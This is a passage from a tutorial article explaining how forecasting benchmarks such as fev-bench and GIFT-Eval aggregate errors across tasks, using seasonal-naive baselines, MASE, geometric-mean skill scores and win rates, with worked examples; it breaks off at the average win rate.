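# Comparing forecasters across many tasks with skill scores and win rates against a seasonal-naive baseline

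## Forecasting tasks, error measures and the seasonal-naive forecast

A forecasting benchmark is a fixed set of prediction problems on which researchers run competing methods and compare the errors. The methods range from simple rules that people can apply by hand to large neural networks trained on billions of past observations. A benchmark with a hundred problems and twenty methods produces a table of two thousand errors. Most readers want a ranking, so researchers commonly summarise the table with a skill score or a win rate. The skill score is the average proportional reduction in error relative to a simple reference, usually the seasonal-naive forecast, which repeats the value observed one season earlier. The win rate is the share of head-to-head comparisons that a method wins. The two summaries can favour different methods, and both depend on how the errors in the table were obtained.

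### Series, horizons and tasks

A time series is a sequence of observations at regular intervals, written $y_1, \dots, y_T$, such as the hourly load on a power grid or a country's yearly output. A forecaster who knows the values up to time $T$ predicts the next $H$ values, where $H$ is the forecast horizon. Many series repeat a pattern, and the seasonal period $m$ is the number of observations in one full cycle, so $m = 12$ for monthly data with a yearly cycle and $m = 24$ for hourly data with a daily one. Yearly data cannot show a cycle within the year, so $m = 1$. Some series have several cycles (shops may sell more on Fridays and Saturdays, and also more in summer). Someone then has to choose $m$, and the choice affects the scores.

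To measure accuracy, researchers hold back the end of a series, let a method forecast it from the earlier part, and compare the forecast with the actual values. Svetunkov (2025) points out in *Rolling Origin* that with only one test, an outlier or a sudden shift in level can make a poor model look better than a more suitable one. Rolling evaluation repeats the test from several cutoff dates. At each cutoff, the method receives all observations up to that date and forecasts the next $H$ observations.

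*fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) uses up to 20 cutoffs for datasets with fewer than 10 series, up to 10 for datasets with 10 to 2,000 series, and one for larger datasets. It averages a method's error over the cutoffs. *GIFT-Eval* (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024) reserves the last tenth of each dataset for testing and splits it into non-overlapping windows, each as long as the horizon.

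A task in a forecasting benchmark is a dataset with a fixed horizon, evaluation dates and error measure. One dataset can supply several tasks. For example, fev-bench has three tasks based on retail sales data from the M5 forecasting competition, which forecast daily sales 28 days ahead, weekly sales 13 weeks ahead and monthly sales 12 months ahead. Each contains 30,490 series. The hourly task on electricity data from the Texas grid operator ERCOT contains eight series, each about 155,000 hours long. In the standard scoring, each task counts once, however many series it contains.

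fev-bench, built mainly by researchers at Amazon, has 100 tasks from seven domains, including energy, retail and cloud computing. GIFT-Eval, from Salesforce AI Research, has 97 tasks, each a combination of a dataset, a sampling frequency and a horizon. Aksu and colleagues count 23 datasets behind these 97 tasks. Shchur and colleagues count 55, apparently because they treat each frequency of a dataset as a separate dataset.

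### The seasonal-naive forecast

The seasonal-naive forecast takes, for each future date, the most recent observation from the same point in the cycle:

$$\hat{y}_{T+h} = y_{T+h-m\lceil h/m \rceil}, \qquad h = 1, \dots, H.$$

The term $\lceil h/m \rceil$ is $h/m$ rounded up. It makes the forecast repeat the last observed cycle when the horizon is longer than one season.

An invented hotel counts its guests by quarter, so $m = 4$. It had 50, 80, 120 and 60 guests in the first year, and 54, 83, 126 and 63 in the second. The seasonal-naive forecast for the third year is 54, 83, 126 and 63. If the horizon is two quarters longer, the forecast repeats 54 and 83. The hotel then has 60, 88, 132 and 66 guests in the third year, so the errors are 6, 5, 6 and 3, which average 5.

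The naive forecast repeats the last observed value for the whole horizon. For the hotel, the forecast is 63 in every quarter, with errors of 3, 25, 69 and 3 and an average error of 25. When $m = 1$, as with yearly data, the formula above reduces to $\hat{y}_{T+h} = y_T$, so the seasonal-naive and naive forecasts are the same.

The seasonal-naive forecast is a good minimum standard because it has no parameters to fit, takes almost no computation, and still captures what is often the strongest regularity in the data. The textbook chapter *Low-hanging fruit* contrasts it with two other simple rules on strongly seasonal series. The naive forecast always lags behind the season, and the historical average is too low in the high season and too high in the low one. If each observation equals the one a cycle earlier plus random noise, no method can beat the seasonal-naive forecast. Simple rules are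 also harder to beat than one might expect. The chapter cites Morlidge's finding that, across several businesses, half of the forecasts were no better than the naive one.

The seasonal-naive forecast ignores any trend, such as the hotel's steady growth, and repeats the last cycle's random variation in the next. A method that fails to beat it is not worth the extra effort, but beating it may be easy on one task and nearly impossible on another.

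### Why raw errors do not average

The hotel's average absolute error of 5 is in guests, while a grid operator's error might be 500 megawatts. The mean of the two numbers, 252.5, has no unit and no meaning, and halving the hotel's error would lower it by only half a per cent. Large series also dominate the average within a single task when one product sells by the thousand and another by the dozen. Armstrong and Collopy (1992), in *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods*, warned that series with large numbers can dominate comparisons, and noted how slowly forecasters had come to see the problem. In a survey of 145 experts published in 1982, practitioners chose the root mean square error more often than any other measure, although it is in the units of the series.

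Percentage errors are the obvious remedy, but they can favor forecasts that are too low. An error of two guests is a larger percentage of a small outcome than of a large one, so a method can lower its average percentage error by forecasting too low. The textbook chapter *Error measures* illustrates this with a fair die. Forecasting the true average, 3.5, gives an expected percentage error of 71%, while forecasting 2 gives 52%. Percentage errors are also undefined when the outcome is zero.

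### MASE

Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed dividing by something else: the error that a naive forecast would have made in the series' own past. The result is the mean absolute scaled error, or MASE. Their denominator used the last-value forecast one step ahead. The version now usual in benchmarks uses the seasonal one. For a single series,

$$\text{MASE} = \frac{1}{a}\cdot\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \left|y_{T+h} - \hat{y}_{T+h}\right|, \qquad a = \frac{1}{T-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{T} \left|y_t - y_{t-m}\right|.$$

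The scale $a$ is the average seasonal-naive error over the observations up to the cutoff. In a task with many series, each series has its own $a$, and the task's MASE is the mean over all series, so a fast-selling product and a slow-selling one count equally.

For the hotel, the differences between the second year and the first are 4, 3, 6 and 3, which gives $a = 4$. The naive forecast has a MASE of 25/4 = 6.25, and the seasonal-naive forecast has a MASE of 5/4 = 1.25. A better method that forecast 58, 87, 130 and 69 would have an average error of 2 and a MASE of 2/4 = 0.5.

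The seasonal-naive forecast's own MASE can differ from 1 because it compares errors in the test period with the series' historical error scale, as *Horizon-resolved Forecastability of Time Series via Auto Mutual Information*, a 2026 study of monthly series, explains. The score rises above 1 if the test period is more turbulent than the past and falls below 1 if it is calmer.

MASE also depends on the horizon, because its denominator always measures errors one season ahead, while the forecast may extend several seasons ahead. For yearly data with a five-year horizon, if the series moves by independent random steps, the naive forecast's expected error grows with the square root of the distance. Its MASE is then about (1 + 1.41 + 1.73 + 2 + 2.24)/5 = 1.68, even though the behaviour of the series has not changed. If the series instead rises by the same amount each year, the MASE is 3.

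A MASE above 1 therefore doesn't mean that a method is bad. *Error measures* reports values of 1.38 for monthly, 1.43 for quarterly and 2.28 for yearly data from competitive algorithms. According to the same chapter, forecasters often miscalculate MASE by taking the denominator from the test period. The result is a defensible measure, but it isn't MASE.

MASE also has limits that no choice of denominator removes. If a series hardly ever changes from one season to the next, its scale $a$ is close to zero and its MASE becomes very large. Shchur and colleagues checked that this does not happen in their tasks. MASE can also be misleading for products that sell rarely. Forecasting the median minimizes absolute error, and the median is zero if a product sells nothing on most days. A flat forecast of zero sales can then have the lowest MASE but be useless for deciding how much to stock.

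### Scaled quantile loss

Many methods predict a range of outcomes as well as a single value. They do it with quantiles: the 0.9 quantile forecast is the number that the outcome should stay below nine times in ten. The quantile loss at level $q$ is

$$\rho_q(y, \hat{y}) = \begin{cases} 2q\,|y-\hat{y}| & \text{if the outcome } y \text{ is above the forecast } \hat{y}, \\ 2(1-q)\,|y-\hat{y}| & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

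If the hotel has 132 guests in the third quarter, a 0.9 quantile forecast of 140 has a loss of 2 × 0.1 × 8 = 1.6. A forecast of 124 is also off by 8 guests but has a loss of 2 × 0.9 × 8 = 14.4, because outcomes above the 0.9 quantile should be rare. At $q = 0.5$, errors in both directions have equal weight, and the loss is the absolute error.

The scaled quantile loss (SQL) adds up these losses over several levels and divides by the same historical scale $a$ as MASE:

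$$\text{SQL} = \frac{1}{a}\cdot\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\ \sum_{q \in \{0.1, \dots, 0.9\}} \rho_q\!\left(y_{T+h}, \hat{y}^{(q)}_{T+h}\right).$$

As with MASE, the SQL of a task with many series is the mean over those series. A method that gave the same number at all nine levels would have an SQL of nine times its MASE, so a forecaster can improve on that only by describing the uncertainty well. Some software averages over the levels instead of summing, which scales every method's score by the same factor and doesn't affect comparisons. The seasonal-naive forecast gives only one number per date, so scoring it with SQL requires giving it a spread. *Low-hanging fruit* suggests adding multiples of the series' standard deviation to the forecast or taking the quantiles from past observations.

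Benchmarks use different error measures. fev-bench uses MASE for single-valued forecasts and SQL for quantile forecasts. GIFT-Eval began in 2024 with a percentage error and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which rates a whole predicted distribution. By 2026, when *t0* presented a new forecasting model, GIFT-Eval's scoring combined MASE and CRPS. *Chronos-2* (2026), which presents another new model, notes that SQL and the weighted quantile loss both approximate CRPS. Its own GIFT-Eval results use the weighted quantile loss, which depends on the scale of the series, so series with larger values have more influence on a task's score.

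### The table of errors

Once every method has run on every task, the results fit in a table with one row per task, one column per method, and one error in each cell. The following invented example has four tasks and shows MASE values for the seasonal-naive forecast S, the naive forecast N, and two methods, A and B.

| Task | S (seasonal naive) | N (naive) | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly load | 1.00 | 4.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
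| Daily sales | 1.00 | 1.25 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Monthly tourism | 1.20 | 2.00 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Yearly output | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 |

S and N have the same error on yearly output because $m = 1$ there. On hourly load, N's error is four times S's, as expected for a series with a strong daily pattern. MASE removes the units but does not make the tasks equally hard. S scores 1.00 on two tasks and 2.00 on another, so an error of 1.00 would be unremarkable on daily sales and very good on yearly output. GIFT-Eval and fev-bench therefore divide each error by the seasonal-naive error on the same task before combining the tasks with a geometric mean.

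Method A has slightly lower error than method B on hourly load, daily sales and monthly tourism. On yearly output, its error is three times that of B and 1.5 times that of a rule that repeats last year's figure. Choosing one of them for all four tasks requires deciding how much A's large error on yearly output matters relative to its small advantages on the other three.

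## How an aggregate skill score is computed

Benchmark designers commonly judge how much A's large error on yearly output matters by dividing each method's error on a task by the error of the seasonal-naive forecast S on that task. The result is the method's relative error. A's relative error is 0.50/1.00 = 0.5 on hourly load and 3.00/2.00 = 1.5 on yearly output.

A method's skill on a task is one minus its relative error, so A has a skill of 50% on hourly load and −50% on yearly output. A skill of 100% means a forecast without error, zero means the same error as the seasonal-naive forecast, and a negative skill means a larger error. Skill cannot exceed 100%, but it has no lower limit. A method with a quarter of the seasonal-naive error has a skill of 75%, while the naive forecast N, which has four times the error of S on hourly load, has a skill of −300%.

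For a single series, the historical scale in MASE does not affect the relative error, because it divides both the forecast's error and the baseline's. The better hotel forecast has a relative error of 2/5 = 0.4 in guests and 0.5/1.25 = 0.4 in MASE, so its skill is 60% either way. In a task with many series, the scales do not cancel, and they determine how much each series counts in the two averages.

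### Skill scores in weather forecasting

Skill scores come from meteorology, where some places and seasons are much easier to predict than others, so a low error in a calm month may reflect the weather more than the forecaster. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, explain that atmospheric scientists introduced skill scores to deal with this problem. The usual reference is a climatological forecast, which uses only the long-run record. For the maximum temperature in Seattle on 4 July, it might be a smoothed version of past temperatures on that date. The seasonal-naive forecast is cruder because it uses only the latest cycle.

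Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, gives the general definition:

$$\text{skill} = \frac{s - s_{\text{ref}}}{s_{\text{perfect}} - s_{\text{ref}}}.$$

Here $s$ is the forecast's score on some accuracy measure, $s_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference's score, and $s_{\text{perfect}}$ is the score of a forecaster who knew the outcome in advance. The skill is the share of the possible improvement over the reference that the forecast achieves. For error measures such as MASE, a perfect forecast scores zero, and the formula reduces to $1 - s/s_{\text{ref}}$. Wheatcroft traces the definition to a 1985 chapter by Murphy and Daan, although Murphy had analysed skill scores in 1973. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts and the UK Met Office use skill scores as headline measures.

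In Wheatcroft's example, a forecasting system has a mean absolute error of 3 and the reference has 4. The skill is 25%, so the average distance between forecast and outcome is 25% smaller. With mean squared errors of 3 and 4, the skill is also 25%, but it is harder to interpret because typical errors, measured by the square root, are only 13% smaller. Wheatcroft concludes that one cannot directly compare skill scores from different accuracy measures, even though they share a scale. In the results of Shchur and colleagues, for example, the pretrained forecasting model Chronos-2 has a skill score of 35.5% with MASE and 47.3% with SQL.

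### The ceiling and the bias

Wheatcroft argues that weather forecasters cannot reach a skill of 1, for reasons outside their control. Their measurements are incomplete and noisy, and small errors in the starting conditions grow, so even a flawless model of the atmosphere could produce only a probability distribution. The skill score would be more useful if $s_{\text{perfect}}$ were replaced with the score of the best forecast possible given the available measurements, but nobody knows that best possible score in practice.

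The highest achievable skill also differs from task to task. Suppose that each observation in a series is a fixed seasonal value plus independent, normally distributed noise. Even a forecaster who knew the seasonal values exactly would have an error equal to the noise in the new observation. The seasonal-naive forecast's error is the difference between the new noise and last season's noise, which is on average $\sqrt{2}$ times as large. The best possible relative error is therefore $1/\sqrt{2} = 0.707$, and no method can have an expected skill above about 29%. If each observation instead equals the previous season's value plus noise, the maximum expected skill is 0%. A skill of 20% would be excellent on the first series but could only arise by luck on the second.

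Wheatcroft also shows that skill scores are biased in small samples. Take two forecasting systems with independent, normally distributed errors of equal size. Neither is better, so the skill of one relative to the other should be zero. With $N$ squared errors from each, however, the expected skill is

$$1 - \frac{N}{N-2},$$

which is −25% for $N = 10$ and about −2% for $N = 100$. The cause is the division. When the reference happens to have a lucky run, the denominator is small and the ratio can become very large, but an unlucky run cannot push the ratio below zero. Wheatcroft would rather report the plain difference between two scores, which has no such bias.

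Pohle, Zahn and Lerch (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons*, prefer skill scores because a difference in average scores often means little by itself. In their example, a skill score of 10% against a simple benchmark might persuade a firm to adopt a new method, while 1% might not justify the extra effort. Their argument suits measures like MASE, since few people could say whether a difference of 0.3 is large. But a grid operator can use a difference of 50 megawatts directly, and converting it to a skill score loses information.

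Some accuracy measures do not allow a meaningful skill score. Pohle and colleagues require the expected score to be positive for every forecast. This rules out the logarithmic score, a common measure for probability forecasts, because it can be negative for continuous quantities. MASE and SQL meet the requirement unless a forecast is perfect.

### Combining relative errors with a geometric mean

A benchmark must combine many relative errors into one number. In *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods*, Armstrong and Collopy made an influential proposal to divide a method's absolute error by that of the random walk, another name for the naive forecast. If the outcome is 115, the method forecasts 120 and the random walk forecasts 105, the relative absolute error is 5/10 = 0.5. They combined these ratios across series with a geometric mean, which is the $n$-th root of the product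 of the $n$ ratios.

Armstrong and Collopy (1992) compared six error measures on 90 annual and 101 quarterly series from the M-competition, a forecasting contest with results published in 1982. They tested whether each measure ranked forecasting methods similarly on different subsamples of the series. The average rank correlation between subsamples was 0.53 for the geometric mean of relative errors and 0.20 for the root mean square error.

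Armstrong and Collopy recommended the geometric mean for tuning a model, because it responds to any improvement on any series. For choosing between methods, which is closer to what a benchmark does, they preferred medians, which are less affected by outliers. The ratio of a method's error to the random walk's error can become very large when the random walk is almost exactly right. To limit extreme values, they replaced ratios below 0.01 with 0.01 and ratios above 10 with 10.

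Their counts suggest that outliers matter less in modern benchmarks. For forecasts of a single date, 2% to 4% of the ratios fell outside these limits. When they summed the errors over the whole horizon before dividing, the share fell to 0.3% for annual series and 0.7% for quarterly series. Benchmarks such as fev-bench average errors over horizon, series and cutoffs before dividing, so extreme ratios should be even rarer.

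### The fev-bench formula

For a method with error $E_i$ on task $i$, where the seasonal-naive forecast has error $E_i^{\text{ref}}$, the aggregate skill score over $R$ tasks is

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \exp\left(\frac{1}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{R} \ln\, \text{clip}\!\left(\frac{E_i}{E_i^{\text{ref}}};\ 0.01,\ 100\right)\right).$$

The calculation has six steps:

1. Divide the method's error on each task by the seasonal-naive error, which gives the relative error.
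2. Clip the relative error: raise anything below 0.01 to 0.01 and lower anything above 100 to 100.
3. Take the natural logarithm. A relative error of 1 becomes 0, smaller ones become negative and larger ones positive.
4. Average the logarithms over all tasks.
5. Apply the exponential function to the average. The result is the geometric mean of the relative errors, because adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the original numbers.
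6. Subtract the result from one.

Without clipping, a single perfect forecast would have a relative error of zero, which would make the geometric mean zero and give the method a skill of 100% however badly it did on other tasks. With clipping, the effect of one extreme relative error depends on the number of tasks. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, changing one relative error from 1 to 0.01 multiplies the geometric mean by $0.01^{1/100} = 0.955$, and changing it from 1 to 100 multiplies the mean by 1.047. On a benchmark of four tasks, changing one relative error from 1 to 0.01 would still multiply the geometric mean by 0.32.

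The limits 0.01 and 100 are equally far from 1 on a logarithmic scale. The older limits of 0.01 and 10 were not, so an extremely good forecast could help a method twice as much as an extremely bad one could hurt it. Shchur and colleagues describe the skill score as ranging from 1 down to minus infinity, but clipping limits it to between −99 and 0.99.

The table applies the formula to methods A and B in the four-task example. No relative error is near the limits, so clipping has no effect.

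| Task | A: relative error | A: logarithm | B: relative error | B: logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly load | 0.50 | −0.693 | 0.60 | −0.511 |
| Daily sales | 0.80 | −0.223 | 0.90 | −0.105 |
| Monthly tourism | 0.75 | −0.288 | 0.80 | −0.223 |
| Yearly output | 1.50 | +0.405 | 0.50 | −0.693 |
| Mean of logarithms | | −0.200 | | −0.383 |
| Geometric mean | 0.819 | | 0.682 | |
| **Aggregate skill score** | **18.1%** | | **31.8%** | |

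B has the higher score although A has the lower error on three of the four tasks. The naive forecast N has a geometric mean of 1.699 and a skill score of −69.9%. S scores 0% by definition.

The proportional difference between two methods comes from the ratio of their geometric means, not the gap between their skill scores. B's skill score is 13.7 percentage points above A's, but its geometric mean is 0.682/0.819 = 0.832 times A's, so its errors are on average 16.8% lower. Shchur and colleagues call this figure the pairwise skill score and report it alongside the main one.

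The same gap in points between two skill scores is a larger proportion of the remaining error when the scores are high. Raising a score from 10% to 15% cuts the remaining error by 5.6%, and raising it from 80% to 85% cuts it by 25%. The documentation of *fev*, the software library behind fev-bench, includes a small sample leaderboard in which the statistical methods AutoTheta and AutoARIMA score 0.126 and 0.113, so AutoTheta's errors are about 1.5% lower.

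Some papers, such as GIFT-Eval (2024), report the geometric mean relative error itself, where lower is better. Without clipping, this equals one minus the skill score and gives the same ranking.

### What the geometric mean weights

In a geometric mean, reciprocal ratios cancel. A method that halves the seasonal-naive error on one task and doubles it on another has relative errors of 1/2 and 2, whose geometric mean is 1, so its skill score is zero. Their arithmetic mean is 1.25, which would make the method look worse than the reference. With the geometric mean, the ranking of methods also doesn't depend on which one is the reference, provided that clipping changes none of the relative errors.

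The logarithm also reduces the small-sample bias that Wheatcroft describes. When two methods are equally good, a ratio of 1/2 is as likely as a ratio of 2, and the logarithms of these two ratios average to zero.

Equal proportional changes in error affect the skill score equally, however small the errors are. Armstrong and Collopy noted that cutting an error from 40 to 20 counts as much as cutting it from 20 to 10 or from 10 to 5. In the four-task example, halving A's MASE on either hourly load (from 0.50 to 0.25) or yearly output (from 3.00 to 1.50) would raise its skill score from 18.1% to 31.1%, although the second change removes six times as much error. Armstrong and Collopy therefore considered relative errors a poor guide for managers, whose losses depend on the amount of error, not its proportion.

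### The ratio of total errors

The obvious alternative is to add up each method's errors first and divide afterwards:

$$\text{skill from totals} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i E_i}{\sum_i E_i^{\text{ref}}}.$$

| | S | N | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total MASE over four tasks | 5.20 | 9.25 | 5.20 | 3.46 |
| Skill from totals | 0% | −77.9% | 0% | 33.5% |
| Skill from geometric mean | 0% | −69.9% | 18.1% | 31.8% |

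B scores about the same either way, but A drops from 18.1% to zero. A's errors are lower than S's by 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 on the first three tasks and higher by 1.0 on yearly output, so the gains and the loss cancel.

The ratio of totals is also an average of the relative errors, weighted by each task's share of the total seasonal-naive error. The weights are 19% each for hourly load and daily sales, 23% for monthly tourism and 38% for yearly output. The geometric mean averages the logarithms of the relative errors, with a weight of 25% on each task, so A's relative error of 0.5 on hourly load lowers the mean more than its 1.5 on yearly output raises it.

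Yearly output has the largest weight because the seasonal-naive forecast has a MASE of 2.00 there. That high value may come only from a long horizon or a turbulent test period, so it is weak evidence of the task's importance. If the historical scale of the yearly series were twice as large, every method's MASE on that task would halve, though the forecasts would be no better or worse. A's skill from totals would rise from 0% to 11.9%, and B's would fall from 33.5% to 29.5%. The geometric means would not change, because the relative errors would be the same.

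fev-bench in fact combines the two calculations. Within a task, it averages the scaled errors over all series and cutoffs before dividing by the seasonal-naive average, which is a ratio of totals. It uses the geometric mean only across tasks. A series with a high seasonal-naive MASE therefore has more influence than its neighbours in the same task, while a task with a high seasonal-naive MASE has no more influence than any other.

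### Smith's objection

The strongest criticism of the geometric mean comes from computer engineering, where researchers have long summarised a machine's speed across many test programs. Fleming and Wallace (1986) recommended dividing each machine's results by those of a reference machine and taking the geometric mean, and Shchur and colleagues cite them in support of their own formula. Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, replied that the method is consistent but "consistently wrong".

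Smith's standard is the total time that a computer needs to finish a given amount of work. In one of his examples, three computers each run two programs of equal size:

| | Computer 1 | Computer 2 | Computer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 (seconds) | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| Program 2 (seconds) | 1,000 | 100 | 20 |
| Total time | 1,001 | 110 | 40 |
| Geometric mean of times | 31.6 | 31.6 | 20 |

The geometric mean is the same for the first two computers, although the first takes nine times as long to finish the work. It can even rank two computers in the opposite order from their average times. Smith took another example from Fleming and Wallace's own paper, in which the first of two programs makes up 60% of the work. Processor Y takes 10 seconds on the first program and 80 on the second, and processor X takes 20 and 40. Y's weighted average time is 36% longer than X's, but its weighted geometric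 mean is 13% lower. Smith advised calculating the total first and dividing by the reference machine's total afterwards, if at all.

A's results in the four-task example follow the same pattern as Computer 1's, with several modest gains and one large loss. The gains outweigh the loss in the geometric mean, which shows an 18.1% improvement, but the total shows none.

The usual objection to adding up forecasting errors across unrelated tasks is that the total has no meaning. Seconds can be added because someone has to wait for all of them, but megawatts can't be added to hotel guests. Armstrong and Collopy cite a re-examination of the M-competition by Chatfield, who found that five of its 1,001 series dominated the rankings by root mean square error. MASE removes the units, but a MASE of 1 on hourly load need not have the same consequences as a MASE of 1 on yearly output.

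This defence works for a public benchmark whose readers have many uses in mind, but not for a company that runs all four forecasts and knows what errors cost. Suppose that a unit of MASE costs the same on daily sales, monthly tourism and yearly output, and $c$ times as much on hourly load. A's cost is then $0.5c + 4.7$ and B's is $0.6c + 2.86$. B is cheaper unless $c$ exceeds 18.4, in which case A's small advantage on hourly load outweighs its failure on yearly output. Such a company should follow Smith by converting the errors into money and adding them up.

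### When a skill score rewards dishonest forecasts

An accuracy measure also affects how people forecast. Statisticians call a score for probability forecasts proper if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they actually believe. Reporting anything else is known as hedging (Jolliffe and Stephenson, 2008, *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*). Improper scores can also mislead honest researchers. Wheatcroft points out that a researcher who tunes a model to an improper score will end up with the wrong parameters, even with unlimited data.

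Gneiting and Raftery (2007) warn that skill scores are "generally improper", even when the underlying score is proper. This is because the reference's error depends on the same outcome as the forecaster's error.

The same thing can happen with forecasts of a single number. Suppose a hotel's seasonal-naive forecast for the next quarter is 100 guests. The manager thinks there is a 60% chance of 110 guests and a 40% chance of 102. Forecasting the median, 110, minimises the expected absolute error.

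| | Forecast 110 | Forecast 102 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected error (guests) | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| Expected relative error | 1.60 | 0.48 |
| Expected error ÷ expected seasonal-naive error | 0.47 | 0.71 |

Suppose the seasonal-naive forecast is 100 guests, and a manager expects 102 guests with probability 0.4 and 110 with probability 0.6. If 102 come, the seasonal-naive error is 2, so a forecast of 110 has a relative error of 8/2 = 4. If 110 come, the seasonal-naive error is 10, so a forecast of 102 has a relative error of 8/10 = 0.8. The expected relative error is 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 for a forecast of 110 and 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 for a forecast of 102. If the manager's bonus depends on the average skill of single forecasts, the manager should therefore announce 102, with an expected skill of 52%, instead of 110, with an expected skill of −60%. Dividing by the seasonal-naive error gives extra weight to outcomes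 close to the seasonal-naive forecast, which moves the best announcement towards that forecast. *Properization* (2018), a paper on repairing improper scores, includes the corresponding result for probability forecasts, that multiplying a proper score by a weight that varies with the outcome makes it improper.

Averaging before dividing largely solves the problem. Over many independent quarters, the average seasonal-naive error approaches 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 10 = 6.8 guests, whatever the manager announces. The honest forecast then has a relative error of 3.2/6.8 = 0.47, against 0.71 for the other. Gneiting and Raftery report that Murphy found the same pattern in 1973 for the Brier skill score. The Brier score is the squared difference between a probability forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The skill score based on it is improper in small samples,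 but the gain from hedging becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows. Mason claimed in 2004 that the Brier skill score is proper in general, but Gneiting and Raftery reject that claim, as do Jolliffe and Stephenson.

A skill score can also be proper in samples of any size if the reference's score does not depend on the outcomes under test. Jolliffe and Stephenson give the example of a climatological forecast whose expected score comes entirely from other data. The denominator is then a constant, and dividing by a constant does not change which forecast is best. *FutureSim* (2026), a test of AI agents on replayed world events, proves that its Brier skill score is strictly proper for each question. The scale in MASE also does not change which forecast is best, because it is computed from observations before the cutoff, which the forecaster cannot affect.

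Pohle and colleagues write that skill scores give forecasters the right incentives. This does not contradict Gneiting and Raftery, because Pohle and colleagues define the skill score as one minus a ratio of expected scores, and the reference's expected score is a fixed number. Benchmarks only have averages over finite samples, so the denominator can vary. In fev-bench, the hourly ERCOT task averages over 20 cutoffs, eight series and 168 hours, so its denominator should be fairly stable. The World Tourism task has 178 series but only two cutoffs, and a shock that hits most countries in the same year would affect both the numerator and the denominator.

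The geometric mean across tasks can also reward forecasters for taking risks that raise their expected error, even if every denominator is constant. For example, suppose a cautious method has a relative error of 1 on every task, and a bold one has 0.4 on half of the tasks and 1.8 on the other half. The bold method's average relative error is 1.1, which is 10% worse. But its geometric mean is $\sqrt{0.4 \times 1.8} = 0.85$, so its skill score is 15%, against 0% for the cautious method. The incentive is weaker when a task averages over many unrelated series, because good and bad results then offset each other within the task, before the logarithm is taken.

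## How pairwise and average win rates are computed

A win rate is the share of tasks on which one method has a lower error than another, regardless of the size of the errors. In the four-task example, method A has a lower error than method B on three tasks, so A's win rate against B is 75%, even though B has the higher skill score.

### The pairwise win rate

Let $E_{ij}$ be the error of method $j$ on task $i$, and let $R$ be the number of tasks. The pairwise win rate of method $j$ against method $k$ is

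$$W_{jk} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{R}\left(\mathbf{1}[E_{ij} < E_{ik}] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[E_{ij} = E_{ik}]\right).$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\dots]$ equals one if the statement in brackets is true and zero if it is false. A task therefore adds 1 for a win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss, and the win rates of two methods against each other always add up to 100%. For the seasonal-naive forecast S, the naive forecast N and methods A and B, the win rates of the row method against the column method are:

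| | S | N | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | – | 87.5% | 25% | 0% |
| N | 12.5% | – | 25% | 0% |
| A | 75% | 75% | – | 75% |
| B | 100% | 100% | 25% | – |

S beats N on three tasks and ties with it on yearly output, where the two forecasts are identical, so its win rate is 3.5/4 = 87.5%. Exact ties are rare between unrelated methods. They mostly occur when two methods make the same forecast, or when a benchmark fills a gap in one method's results with another method's score. Some comparisons don't count a tie as half a win. The GIFT-Eval analysis in *t0*, for example, counts only strictly lower errors as wins, so a tie counts as a loss for both methods.

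The pairwise win rate needs no reference forecast. It depends only on which of the two forecasters has the lower error on each task, so dividing both errors by the seasonal-naive error doesn't change it, and tasks can be measured in different units, such as megawatts and hotel guests. The drawback is that the size of a win or loss doesn't count either. A's MASE on yearly output could rise from 3 to 300, or fall from 3 to 2.01, without changing any number in the table.

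One partial remedy is to treat small differences as ties. The software package evaluma, which ranks machine-learning models, has a threshold for this. The toy benchmark in evaluma's *Ranking Models by Head-to-Head Dominance* compares four models on seven datasets. A threshold of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 turns 10 of the 42 comparisons into ties and leaves the ranking unchanged.

In the four-task example, the choice of threshold for a win can reverse the winner. A's error is 17% lower than B's on hourly load, 11% lower on daily sales and 6% lower on monthly tourism. If a win requires an error at least 10% lower, monthly tourism becomes a tie and A's win rate against B falls to 62.5%. If it requires at least 20%, all three of A's wins become ties, only B's win on yearly output remains, and B leads by 62.5% to 37.5%.

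### "Percentage better" in the M-competitions

Forecasters used win rates long before the current benchmarks. *The Accuracy of Extrapolation (Time Series) Methods* (Makridakis, Andersen and colleagues, 1982) reported the results of the M-competition, in which experts ran 24 methods on up to 1,001 series. Its five accuracy measures included the average ranking and Percentage Better, the percentage of times that one method had a smaller error than another. The paper tabulated Percentage Better for four methods against all the others: the naive forecast, a seasonally adjusted version of it, and the established statistical methods Box-Jenkins and Winters' exponential smoothing.

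*Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods* describes a narrower version, Percent Better, which is the percentage of forecasts on which a method is more accurate than the random walk. According to the University of Nicosia's *M3 competition* page, the organisers of that later contest again used both percentage better and average ranking.

These older measures compare forecasts series by series, and the M-competition also broke them down by how far ahead the forecast was. fev-bench compares only task averages, so its daily M5 task, which has 30,490 series, produces a single win or loss for each pair of methods. A method can lose on most of the series and still win the task if it wins the others by large enough margins.

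Hyndman and Koehler left rankings and percentage better out of their comparison in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, objecting that rankings depend on the number of methods compared and that neither measure shows the size of the errors. Shchur and colleagues acknowledge that win rates don't reflect the size of differences and change as models are added to the benchmark, so they also report a skill score.

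### The average win rate

The pairwise table for 21 methods contains 210 separate comparisons. To get one number for each method, benchmarks average its pairwise win rates over all its competitors. With $M$ methods in the field,

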